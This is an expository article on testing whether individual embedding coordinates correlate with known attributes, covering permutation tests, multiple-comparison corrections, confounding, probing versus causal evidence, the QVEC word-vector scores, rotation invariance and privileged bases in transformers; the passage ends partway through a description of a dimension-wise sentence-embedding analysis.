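# Correlating embedding dimensions with known attributes: what it detects and how to test it

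## Embeddings, attributes and what a correlation between them can show

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an item, such as a word, a sentence, a film viewer or a patch of land. A learning algorithm sets the numbers during training, and the list has the same length for every item. Word embeddings usually come from continuous text. The algorithm adjusts each word's numbers until they help predict which other words appear nearby, so words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar lists. A neural network's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output, are also embeddings of the input.

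Nobody decides in advance what any one number in an embedding should represent, such as the 412th entry of a 768-number sentence embedding. To find out, a researcher can take a known property of the embedded items, such as a rating, a measurement or a yes/no label, and check whether it correlates with that number. This takes little computation and no access to the training process, but it goes wrong easily.

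Each number in an embedding is a coordinate, also called a neuron when it is a single unit of a network. A direction is a weighted combination of coordinates, and projecting an item onto it gives one number. An attribute is a property of the items that people know independently of the embedding. Probing is the general name for testing whether an attribute can be read from an embedding. The following table has six items and invented numbers.

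| Item | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Direction | Size rating (1–9) | Animal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ant | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.38 | 1 | 1 |
| mouse | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| dog | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 3 | 1 |
| bicycle | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.34 | 4 | 0 |
| car | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.50 | 5 | 0 |
| ship | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.52 | 9 | 0 |

The value along the direction is −0.6 times coordinate 1 plus 0.8 times coordinate 2. For the ship, this is −0.36 − 0.16 = −0.52.

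### Measuring the association

The Pearson correlation r measures how closely two columns of numbers follow a straight line. For a coordinate x and an attribute a, with averages x̄ and ā,

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)² ].

The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Coordinate 1 averages 0 and the size ratings average 4. The products in the numerator add up to 5.4, and the two sums of squares are 0.80 and 40, so r = 5.4 / √32 = 0.95.

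A yes/no label needs no new formula. Code yes as 1 and no as 0, and Pearson's r becomes

r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √[p(1 − p)],

where M₁ and M₀ are the coordinate's averages in the two groups, s is its standard deviation over all items (dividing by n), and p is the share of items with the label. Statisticians call this the point-biserial correlation. The animals average −0.27 on coordinate 1 and the other items 0.27, which gives r = −0.73. The last factor matters more than it seems to. It equals 0.5 when half the items have the label and only about 0.1 when one item in a hundred does, so a gap of one standard deviation between the groups produces r = 0.5 with the common label and r = 0.1 with the rare one.

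The Spearman correlation is Pearson's r computed on ranks. The dog ranks above the bicycle on coordinate 1 but below it on size, and the other four items have the same rank on both, so the Spearman correlation is 0.94. Using ranks makes the measure sensitive to any steady rise, straight or curved, and stops a single extreme item from dominating. In the Pearson calculation, the ship contributes 3.0 of the numerator's 5.4. Neither measure detects a coordinate that is high for very small and very large things and low for those in between.

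Training a probe is different from correlating single coordinates with an attribute, although people often discuss the two together. In the procedure that *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes, the researcher freezes the original model, computes its embeddings, and trains a second model to predict the attribute from them. A linear probe learns one weight per coordinate, so it can detect an attribute that the embedding spreads over many coordinates, which a search through single coordinates would miss. In the table, the direction correlates with the animal label at 0.99, while the two coordinates alone correlate with it at −0.73 and 0.91.

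But the weights −0.6 and 0.8 were fitted to the labels, and a linear probe with 768 weights can almost always reproduce any attribute on 300 items, even random numbers. Its score is meaningful only on items it did not train on, and even then should be interpreted with caution. Belinkov describes a control by Hewitt and Liang, who gave words random labels and trained the same probe on them. They called the difference between the real score and the random-label score selectivity. Linear probes tended to have high selectivity and more flexible probes low selectivity, which suggests that the flexible probes owed part of their accuracy to memorising words.

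Correlating one coordinate with one attribute requires no fitted weights, so this problem arises only when someone chooses among coordinates. Canonical correlation analysis, by contrast, fits weights to two sets of variables to find the pair of directions, one in each set, that correlate most strongly.

### The p-value and the permutation test

With six items, a coordinate and an attribute can line up by chance. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis, a precise statement that there is nothing to find, were true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers often call a result significant when p is below 0.05. The usual choice here is a two-sided test, which counts large correlations of either sign as extreme, because nobody knows beforehand whether a coordinate should rise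 or fall as the attribute increases.

For embeddings, the natural null hypothesis is that the attribute is unrelated to the coordinate, so every assignment of attribute values to items was equally likely. A permutation test simulates this by keeping the coordinate fixed, repeatedly shuffling the attribute values among the items, and recomputing r each time.

The table is small enough to check every possible labelling. There are 20 ways to assign three animal labels among six items. Four of them, including the true one, give a correlation with coordinate 1 of at least 0.73 in absolute value, so p = 4/20 = 0.20. With only six items, a correlation this large is unremarkable, though it would be striking in a sample of thousands. Even a coordinate that separated the animals perfectly could not give a p-value below 2/20 = 0.10.

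With 300 items the arrangements are far too many to list, so the researcher draws B random shuffles and computes

p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as extreme) / (B + 1).

The p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1), where B is the number of shuffles and b is the number that match or beat the real arrangement. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why the plain proportion, b/B, is wrong. If the null hypothesis holds, the real arrangement is just one more random arrangement, equally likely to hold any rank among the B + 1. Its rank is b + 1, and the probability of a rank that good or better is (b + 1)/(B + 1). The added 1s therefore count the real arrangement. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) reaches the same result by including the unshuffled arrangement in the pool from the start, after which the plain proportion is correct.

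Leaving out the added 1s can cause a large error when B is small. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, the plain proportion b/B passes if b is 0 or 1, which happens by chance in 2 cases out of 21, or 9.5% of the time. With the 1s included, only b = 0 passes, which happens by chance in 1 case out of 21, or 4.8% of the time. Random shuffles can repeat one another or reproduce the original order, and Phipson and Smyth show that this makes the formula's p-values slightly too large. The difference is negligible with a few hundred items and a reasonably varied attribute.

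### Thousands of tests at once

Embeddings have many coordinates, so correlating each one with every attribute can produce many false positives. With 300 items, an embedding of 768 coordinates and 10 attributes, there are 768 × 10 = 7,680 tests. If the embedding is pure noise, each test still has a 5% chance of giving p < 0.05, so on average 7,680 × 0.05 = 384 correlations will appear significant. This average holds even when the coordinates are correlated with one another, but the count then varies more around it.

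How large are these accidental correlations? For roughly normal data a correlation r over n items converts to

t = r × √[(n − 2) / (1 − r²)], or turned round, r = t / √(n − 2 + t²),

and standard tables of the t distribution give the value of t for any p. With n = 300 there are 298 degrees of freedom.

| Situation | Two-sided p | t | Size of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test at the 0.05 level | 0.05 | 1.97 | 0.11 |
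| Typical largest of 768 noise correlations | 0.0009 | 3.35 | 0.19 |
| Typical largest of 7,680 noise correlations | 0.00009 | 3.97 | 0.22 |
| 0.05 divided by 7,680 | 0.0000065 | 4.59 | 0.26 |

For the top row, r = 1.97 / √(298 + 3.88) = 0.113. "Typical largest" means the median, the value that the largest of 768 independent noise correlations has an even chance of exceeding. Its p satisfies (1 − p)⁷⁶⁸ = 0.5, which gives p = 0.0009 and r = 0.19. Coordinates that partly duplicate one another act like fewer tests, so their largest correlation tends to be somewhat lower.

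The second row describes a very common practice, in which a researcher picks one attribute, scans 768 coordinates, and reports the one with the strongest correlation. Even when no coordinate is related to the attribute, half the time the best one will have a correlation above 0.19, and a p-value below 0.001 if the researcher doesn't correct for the other 767 tests. The single-test threshold in the first row is a correlation of 0.113, which accounts for only 1.3% of the variance (r squared), so a coordinate can pass it and still represent the attribute very poorly.

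### Correcting for the number of tests

Two error rates are in general use. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive across all the tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant, with the share counted as zero when no result is significant. Benjamini and Hochberg introduced the false discovery rate in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (1995) because they thought that many researchers could accept a few errors among many findings, and that the stricter family-wise standard made them miss too many real effects.

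The Bonferroni correction controls the family-wise error rate. It compares each p-value with α/m, where m is the number of tests and α is the tolerated error rate. The m chances of error, each at most α/m, add up to at most α, whether or not the tests are independent. For 7,680 tests the threshold is 0.05/7,680, or 0.0000065, and with 300 items a correlation must reach about 0.26 to pass.

Holm's method gives the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and never rejects fewer null hypotheses. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that fails. Every p-value before that one counts as significant. The gain is noticeable with a dozen tests but slight with thousands. With 7,680 tests, the threshold is only 1.3% higher after a hundred rejections.

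The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate at a chosen level q. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank i for which the i-th p-value is at most (i/m) × q, where m is the number of tests. All results up to that rank count as significant, including any whose p-value exceeds the threshold for its own rank. The cut-off is higher when more of the p-values are small.

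Benjamini and Hochberg analysed 15 comparisons from a trial of two heart-attack treatments in 421 patients. Nine of the p-values were below 0.05, and the smallest five were 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0019, 0.0095 and 0.0201. Three results pass Bonferroni's threshold of 0.05/15 = 0.0033. The same three pass under Holm's method, because the fourth p-value exceeds 0.05/12 = 0.0042. Under the Benjamini-Hochberg method, the threshold for the fourth is 4/15 × 0.05 = 0.0133, so it also passes, but no later one does. The fourth comparison was on mortality, and the trial's investigators had claimed a mortality benefit without any correction.

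Whether to control the false discovery rate or the family-wise error rate depends on how the results will be used. If the goal is to screen an embedding for coordinates to test further, a list with about one in twenty expected to be false is fine. A paper whose main claim is that one particular neuron encodes one particular concept should meet the family-wise standard, because the claim depends on a single result. The original proof of the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee assumes that the test statistics are independent, and the statistics for an embedding's coordinates seldom are. The number of tests, m, has to include every test the researcher tried, which is often many more than the paper reports.

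A permutation test with B shuffles cannot produce a p-value smaller than 1/(B + 1), which limits what can survive a correction for multiple tests. With 7,680 tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/7,680 = 1/153,600, so even the strongest correlation needs at least 153,599 shuffles to reach it. A researcher who runs the customary 999 and then applies Bonferroni will therefore find nothing significant. Benjamini-Hochberg is less strict, but the minimum p-value still limits it. With 9,999 shuffles, no p-value can be smaller than 0.0001, and the procedure's threshold first exceeds that at rank 16 (16/7,680 × 0.05 = 0.000104), so it declares either at least 16 of the 7,680 results significant or none.

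The plain proportion, without the 1s, is not a safe solution, because it can return zero for a correlation that is only noise, and zero survives any correction. Phipson and Smyth calculated that testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each would yield about 30 p-values of zero even if no gene had a real effect. In the embedding example, the same mistake would let about eight noise correlations pass any correction.

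### Chance, a third variable, dependent samples

A correlation is spurious when it does not support the claim someone bases on it. This can happen for reasons other than chance, but the corrections above address only chance.

A confounder, a variable related to both the embedding and the attribute, can produce a correlation that is real but misleading. In the small table, size is a confounder. Coordinate 1 correlates at −0.73 with being an animal, but it also correlates at 0.95 with size, and the animals on the list happen to be small. The partial correlation, which is calculated after removing the linear effect of size from both the coordinate and the animal label, is only 0.05. Coordinate 1 therefore follows size, and its apparent link to animals comes from the choice of items.

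More data would not have helped. With 3,000 items chosen in the same lopsided way, the correlation would remain near −0.73 and the p-value would be tiny. A permutation test does not help either, because shuffling the labels breaks their link to size as well as to the coordinate. The test correctly rejects "no association at all", but it cannot show whether size explains the association. The study design has to separate the label from size, by including large animals and small objects, comparing items of equal size, or adjusting for size if measurements are available.

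Dependent samples make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose the 300 items are sentences generated from 30 templates, ten from each, and the ten are near-copies with the same attribute value. The effective sample size is then about 30, which raises the single-test threshold for r from 0.11 to 0.36. A correlation of 0.25 would be well above the threshold for 300 observations but below the one for 30. Neighbouring places on a map, frames from one video and ratings by one person are dependent in similar ways. The permutation test is also affected, since Phipson and Smyth list independent and identically distributed observations under the null hypothesis as its one assumption. Shuffling the attribute between individual sentences breaks up the templates and makes the null distribution far too narrow. Shuffling it between whole templates preserves the dependence.

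*Latent space projections and atlases* (2025) illustrates two of these problems. It correlated features that neural networks had learned from brain images with anatomical structures. The raw correlations looked high, but many were not statistically significant, and correcting for spatial dependence between brain regions changed the results again. The same pattern appeared in every group comparison in the dataset.

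### Readable, put there by training, used

A correlation that holds up with enough items, a proper correction, no obvious confounder and independent samples supports the claim that the attribute can be read from the embedding. It doesn't show that training put the attribute there or that the model uses it, though people commonly make these claims too. Either can be false even when the attribute is readable.

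In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether a probe can detect an attribute in embeddings even when the training task doesn't require it. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then probed the sentence embeddings for the tense of the main verb. They trained one set of networks on ordinary sentence pairs and another only on past-tense pairs, where tense could not help with any decision. If the task caused the networks to represent tense, the probe should have been less accurate on the second set, but it was about as accurate on both. In the simplest network, which adds up the embeddings of a sentence's words, the probe scored 82.4% after ordinary training and 82.2% after past-tense training, compared with 50% for guessing.

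Most of the tense information came from the training of the word embeddings, not from the sentence task. All these networks started from word embeddings trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started the simplest network from random word embeddings instead, the probe's score for tense fell from 83.7% to 60.1%. The remaining ten points above guessing fit their finding, from synthetic tasks, that networks can encode a property that is only noise with respect to the task.

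Testing the claim about training therefore requires comparing embeddings that had that training with embeddings that did not. The extreme version of this comparison uses a network with the same architecture but random weights. This check is necessary because *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports significant correlations with sentiment labels even in such a network.

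It is even harder to tell whether the model uses the attribute, because a correlation between the embedding and the attribute doesn't measure what the model does afterwards. An activation can hold information that no later step uses, including what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as leftovers from earlier processing. Finding out requires changing the activation and checking whether the output changes.

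Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, make this point using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of evidence. Their example is a language model's refusal to answer a request. If activations at some layer correlate with refusal, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but the layer does not necessarily compute it. An earlier layer could encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. This is the third-variable problem again, inside the network. An experiment that alters the activations can rule it out, although success on the tested prompts would not prove that this mechanism is the only one or that it works the same way on new prompts.

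The results of such experiments are mixed. Belinkov reports that when Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe's gradients to adjust a language model's activations, the model got better at examples built to test subject-verb agreement, which suggests that the probe had found something the model used. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a model's activations and found that removing an easily probed property did not necessarily do much damage.

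Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how far the features aligned with a probe can differ from those that affect a model's answers. They used a linear probe that predicts from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model, whether a statement is true. They broke the probe into features using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of thousands. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction and, separately, by how strongly the model's true/false answer responded to them. Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists. Deleting features that were on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many they deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features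 flipped 1%.

The headline numbers shrink under a stricter check. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the rates were 12.2% for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only ones. The shared features still rank higher and random features still have almost no effect, but on this evidence the probe-only features have a considerable effect too. The evidence also comes from only one model doing one task.

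More data may not bring the direction a probe reads closer to the direction the network uses. In *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), probes fitted by ordinary least squares decoded the target variable in a toy network, but intervening along their directions did not change the network's output as it should have, even when the probe had trained on every possible input. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, gave directions that mostly worked under intervention, provided the researchers set the penalty by testing interventions rather than by decoding accuracy.

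For many embeddings, we can't run an experiment to test whether later computation uses an attribute. A published table of word vectors or satellite embeddings comes without any later computation, so the question arises only when someone builds a system that uses the table. Until then, a correlation can show that the attribute is readable from the embedding and, with a suitable comparison, that a particular kind of training made it readable.

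## Word vectors matched to linguistic features, and the choice of axes

The most direct way to compare two sets of word vectors is to build the same application on each, such as a sentiment classifier, and see which works better. This is slow and doesn't show what the vectors contain. Tsvetkov, Faruqui and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of Word Vector Representations by Subspace Alignment*, proposed QVEC, a score that is faster to compute. It correlates each coordinate of the vectors with each property in a list of known linguistic properties and adds up the best matches.

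### How QVEC works

The properties come from SemCor, a collection of texts in which annotators marked each word's sense using the dictionary database WordNet. WordNet sorts nouns and verbs into 41 broad classes called supersenses, 26 for nouns and 15 for verbs. For each noun and verb that occurs at least five times in SemCor, Tsvetkov and colleagues calculated the proportion of its occurrences in each class. This gave a matrix of 4,199 words by 41 properties. The word "duck", for example, has 0.69 under verbs of motion and 0.31 under animals, while "chicken" has 0.67 under food and 0.33 under animals.

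The next step is to compute the Pearson correlation of every coordinate with every property, which for vectors with 300 coordinates means 12,300 correlations. QVEC then matches coordinates to properties so that the matched correlations have the largest possible sum:

QVEC = max over A of Σᵢ Σⱼ r(xᵢ, sⱼ) × aᵢⱼ, with Σⱼ aᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every i.

Here xᵢ is coordinate i across all the words, sⱼ is property j, and aᵢⱼ is 1 if the two are matched and 0 if not. The constraint allows each coordinate at most one property, but any number of coordinates can share a property. Each coordinate can therefore be matched separately, and the maximum is the sum of each coordinate's highest correlation with any property, leaving out those that are negative.

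The matches also label the coordinates. In one set of 50-coordinate vectors, a coordinate matched the class of body nouns at r = 0.26, and the words with the highest values on it included "amputated", "sprained", "palsy" and "concussion". These words fit the label, but the correlation accounts for only 7% of the coordinate's variance. Most matches are weaker. Scores for 300-coordinate vectors ranged from 19.7 to 42.1, which is an average best match of 0.07 to 0.14 per coordinate.

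### How well the score predicted performance

Tsvetkov and colleagues trained 11 kinds of word vectors on the same billion words of Wikipedia and used each to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They report a correlation of 0.87 between QVEC scores and classification accuracy, but the figures printed in the paper give only 0.60, probably because of a misprint. The paper lists one model, CBOW, at 90.0% accuracy, almost nine points above any other, yet ranks it second on this task. Changing 90.0 to 80.0 brings the correlation to 0.86.

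Adding repeat training runs of five of the models brought the comparison to 21 sets of vectors, and the correlation was 0.88. But repeat runs of the same model are near-copies, so the effective sample size is closer to 11 than to 21. On the same 21 sets, QVEC correlated at 0.74 with accuracy at sorting newsgroup posts by topic and at 0.75 with accuracy at detecting metaphors. Its correlations with three tests of word similarity ranged from 0.34 to 0.68. The rank correlation between QVEC and sentiment accuracy was 0.78 for vectors with 300 coordinates but only 0.32 for vectors with 50.

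Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) argued in *Evaluating Word Embedding Models* that agreement with hand-made vectors is a poor guide to downstream performance, because vectors learned from the statistics of text perform much better than hand-made ones.

### The score that random numbers get

QVEC adds up each coordinate's highest correlation with any of 41 linguistic features, so even random coordinates get a positive score. Over 4,199 words, a chance correlation has a standard deviation of about 1/√4,198 = 0.015. If the 41 correlations are independent and normally distributed, the largest is on average 2.17 standard deviations above zero, or about 0.034, so 300 random coordinates would score about 10. That is about half the 19.7 scored by the weakest real vectors in the comparison, which were made by latent semantic analysis (LSA).

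The noise score also grows with the number of coordinates. A thousand random coordinates would score about 34, which is higher than the scores of four of the eleven real models with 300 coordinates. Tsvetkov and colleagues recognised that larger vectors score higher and restricted QVEC to comparing vectors of the same size. Within one size, noise alone would give every model about the same score, so it can't explain why the better-scoring models did better on the tasks. Noise still matters to anyone who uses the labels, because random coordinates get labels too. A label is credible only if its correlation is larger than the highest correlation likely to occur by chance among 12,300.

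### Rotating the space

Methods such as LSA, GloVe and word2vec learn two vectors for each word, a word vector w and a context vector c for the word's appearances as a neighbour. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, point out that the training objectives of all three depend on these vectors only through dot products, w·c, in which one multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. If R is a rotation, then RᵀR is the identity matrix and

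(Rw)·(Rc) = wᵀRᵀRc = w·c.

Rotating all the word and context vectors together therefore gives a solution that fits the text exactly as well as the original. Distances and angles between words stay the same, and only the individual coordinates change. The fit also stays the same if any invertible matrix is applied to the word vectors and the matching inverse is applied to the context vectors. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) counts K × K degrees of freedom in the choice of this matrix for vectors with K coordinates, or 90,000 for vectors with 300.

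An example with two coordinates shows how this affects correlations. Suppose that x and y are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that an attribute is identical to x. Rotating the axes by an angle θ gives the new coordinates

u = x cos θ + y sin θ and v = −x sin θ + y cos θ.

Both have the same variance as before, so the attribute's correlations with them are cos θ and −sin θ.

| Rotation | r with first coordinate | r with second coordinate | QVEC |
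|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| θ = −45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| θ = 45° | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0.71 |

All three rows describe the same points. From the first row, a researcher would report that one coordinate encodes the attribute perfectly. From either of the other rows, they would report that two coordinates each account for half its variance. QVEC is twice as high in the middle row as in the last because it adds up signed correlations, so even reversing the sign of a coordinate can change it.

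In a larger space, testing coordinates one at a time can miss the attribute. If a rotation spreads it evenly over 300 uncorrelated coordinates, its correlation with each has magnitude 1/√300, or about 0.058. With 300 items, that is well below the 0.11 needed for significance in a single test, even though a direction in the space still reproduces the attribute exactly.

### Canonical correlation analysis

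Tsvetkov, Faruqui and Dyer (2016), in *Correlation-based Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vector Representations*, acknowledged that the axes of word embeddings are generally arbitrary and replaced the matching with canonical correlation analysis (CCA). Let X be the matrix of embeddings, with one row per coordinate and one column per word, and S the matrix of properties for the same words. Then

QVEC-CCA = max over v and w of r(Xᵀv, Sᵀw).

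The vector v contains one weight per coordinate, and w one weight per property. Xᵀv is therefore a list with one number per word, the word's position along a direction in the embedding, and Sᵀw is the same for a weighted mixture of properties. CCA chooses both sets of weights to make the two lists correlate as strongly as possible. In terms of covariance matrices, it maximises

vᵀΣ_XS w / √(vᵀΣ_XX v × wᵀΣ_SS w),

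which has an exact solution through eigenvalues.

Rotating the embedding does not change the result, because the weights can rotate with it: (RX)ᵀ(Rv) = XᵀRᵀRv = Xᵀv. In the example with two coordinates, the canonical correlation is 1 in every row of the table. QVEC-CCA is also a single correlation rather than a sum, so it can't exceed 1.

The table below compares how strongly the two scores correlated with downstream performance. The last two rows come from *Massively Multilingual Word Embeddings* (Ammar, Mulcaire and colleagues, 2016), which applied both scores to 17 sets of vectors covering English, Italian and Danish.

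| Task | QVEC | QVEC-CCA |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup topics | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Metaphor detection | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Sentiment | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Parsing | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Multilingual document classification | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Multilingual parsing | 0.44 | 0.27 |

In the two English syntax rows, the properties are part-of-speech tags instead of supersenses. QVEC-CCA does better on four tasks and worse on two, so the case for it rests more on the mathematics than on these results.

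QVEC-CCA cannot show what a single coordinate represents. The weights in v can involve all 300 coordinates and would change if the embedding were rotated, so the method cannot label coordinate 17 as the one for body nouns. It also reports only the best pair of directions, so vectors that captured one mixture of properties very well and missed the rest could still score highly.

Vectors with more dimensions reach higher canonical correlations by chance, so the ceiling of 1 does not fully achieve the comparability between vectors of different sizes that Tsvetkov and colleagues intended. Fitting 300 random coordinates to a single random property over 4,199 words explains on average 300/4,198 of its variance, or 7%, a correlation of about 0.27. With 1,000 random coordinates, the correlation is about 0.49. Choosing the best mixture of 41 properties raises both figures. A canonical correlation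 therefore needs a permutation test that refits the weights after every shuffle.

### Where single coordinates can be special

Whether the axes are arbitrary depends on what the network does with the coordinates. In a network with only linear layers, the next layer can undo any rotation, so, as *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) explains, an individual neuron carries no significant information. Most networks also apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, so their design favours the axes on which that function operates. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, which turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the axes are first rotated by 45 degrees, the same point becomes (0, −1.41), which ReLU turns into (0, 0), and no later layer can recover what was lost.

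Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain neurons of this kind in their MLP layers. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. They also found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do.

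The residual stream is the vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds its output to, and researchers often use it as the embedding of a word or sentence. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) showed that its axes are not arbitrary, although they should be, because every layer reads and writes it through a linear transformation. In a model with 200 million parameters, a typical layer had extreme values in 20 to 60 of its 1,280 coordinates. As a general measure, the paper used kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme values are more common. If the axes were arbitrary, the numbers in an activation vector should look normally distributed. Their kurtosis was far above 3, and it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

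Elhage and colleagues ruled out the network's normalisation step and found strong evidence against rounding errors, which left the optimiser, Adam, as the main suspected cause of the favoured axes. Adam scales each weight's update according to the recent size of its gradient, so its steps depend on the axes in which the network stores its weights. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, trained a small language model with plain stochastic gradient descent and found no favoured axes. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) similarly reports that running Adam in a rotated set of axes brought the kurtosis close to 3 without hurting performance.

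Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, traced the effect to Adam's squaring of each gradient entry, because squaring before a rotation gives a different result from squaring after it. In a transformer's attention heads, two weight matrices affect the attention scores only through their product, much as word and context vectors affect a word-embedding model's loss. Singh trained pairs of networks that started out computing the same function but had these matrices rotated differently. The networks in each pair stayed equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training their matrix products differed by 56% relative to their size.

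These experiments show that training with Adam depends on the axes, but not that any coordinate represents a recognisable attribute. A coordinate can have extreme values without corresponding to any named linguistic feature.

### Random rotation as a null hypothesis

Shuffling an attribute's values among words tests whether the attribute is related to the embedding at all. If it is, the best-matching coordinate will usually pass this test even if the axes are arbitrary, because a random direction also correlates somewhat with the attribute. Testing whether a particular coordinate is special requires a different null hypothesis, that the embedding's own axes match the attribute no better than randomly rotated axes do.

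To test it, the researcher records the strongest correlation, in absolute value, between the attribute and any coordinate, then repeats the search after each of many random rotations of the whole embedding. The p-value formula is the same as in a permutation test, with rotations in place of shuffles. Each rotation preserves every distance between items and all the information a linear probe could extract. The search covers all the coordinates after each rotation because the original search did too.

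*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) used gradual rotations to test whether two networks share axes or only the overall geometry of their representations. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, extended this approach to linguistic attributes in the residual streams of 12 language models. For each attribute, they picked the coordinate that correlated best with it on 60% of the items and measured the correlation on a separate 20%, which removes the upward bias that QVEC has on noise. They repeated this after random rotations.

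| Attribute | Original minus rotated r | Models where original axes did better |
|---|---|---|
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammatical or ungrammatical sentence | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Correct category (caterpillars are insects) | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Sensory ratings of words | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

The original axes have a small, fairly consistent advantage, but they are far from the best available. De Varda and colleagues also trained a rotation to align the axes with the attributes, and it beat the original axes in all 12 models on every attribute set. A single rotation fitted to all the attributes at once did as well as separate ones, so one set of axes can match all these attributes better than the original axes do.

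The advantage seems to come mostly from training. De Varda and colleagues compared pairs of models that differed only in their random seed. The original axes matched across the pair better than rotated ones by 0.003 on average before training, which was not significant, and by 0.014 at the end of training.

Their significance tests support a claim about models in general, not about any one neuron. They used ten rotations, so the smallest possible p-value within one model was 1/11, or 0.09. Instead, they averaged over the rotations and tested the difference across the 12 models. After Holm's correction, every attribute set had p ≤ 0.016. But the 12 models belong to only six families, and include four sizes of GPT-2 and three of Mamba. If each family counted once, the smallest possible two-sided p-value from the same test would be 2/64, or 0.03, before correction.

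Coordinates with very large variance can also distort the comparison. Rescaling a coordinate doesn't change its own correlation with an attribute, but it changes how much that coordinate contributes to the rotated axes. If one coordinate is much larger than the rest, most rotated axes become noisy copies of it, and the original axes show higher correlations for a reason unrelated to the attribute. The residual stream has such coordinates. de Varda and colleagues left out the first token of each sentence, and the last when it was punctuation or a special token, because activations there were orders of magnitude larger than elsewhere and had inflated their results. Standardising the coordinates before rotating them is a sensible second check.

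## Testing every coordinate against every label

Researchers often look for the coordinate that encodes negation, or the neuron that responds to a diagnosis, by testing every candidate and reporting the one that best matches the label. Three recent searches do this, one on sentence embeddings, one on a model for medical tables and one on the features of a sparse autoencoder. They differ most in how they handle the number of tests.

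### Sentence pairs that differ in one property

Karwa and Singh (2025), in *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, had a language model write 1,000 sentence pairs for each of nine linguistic properties. The two sentences in a pair differ only in that property. For example, one negation pair is "The project is successful" and "The project is not successful". The dataset, called LDSP-10, also includes a control set of 1,000 pairs of unrelated sentences.

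They embedded each sentence with BERT, a language model from 2018, by averaging its final-layer activations over the sentence's tokens (words and word pieces). This gives 768 coordinates. They did the same with the models GPT-2 and MPNet. Since both sentences in a pair have the same subject matter, subtracting one embedding from the other cancels most of what the two embeddings share.

The main test was the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which they ran on each coordinate separately. It takes the coordinate's difference within every pair, ranks the differences by absolute size, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones:

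W = Σ Rᵢ, over all pairs i with a positive difference.

The ranks of 1,000 pairs add up to 500,500. If the property doesn't shift the coordinate, positive and negative differences are equally likely at every rank, so W should be near half that total, or 250,250. The further W is from 250,250, the smaller the p-value.

Karwa and Singh combined this test with two other measures. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another, here how much a coordinate's value x reveals about whether a sentence came first or second in its pair, y:

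I = Σ P(x, y) × log[ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ].

They sorted each coordinate's values into ten bins to estimate these probabilities. Unlike a correlation, mutual information also detects curved relations. The third measure came from recursive feature elimination. They trained a logistic regression, a linear model for yes/no labels, to tell first sentences from second ones, removed the coordinates with the least weight, and repeated this until 20 coordinates were left. The combined score is

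EDI = 0.6 × (−log p) + 0.2 × I + 0.2 × |weight|,

with each of the three parts rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a weight of 0 for eliminated coordinates. EDI stands for Embedding Dimension Importance.

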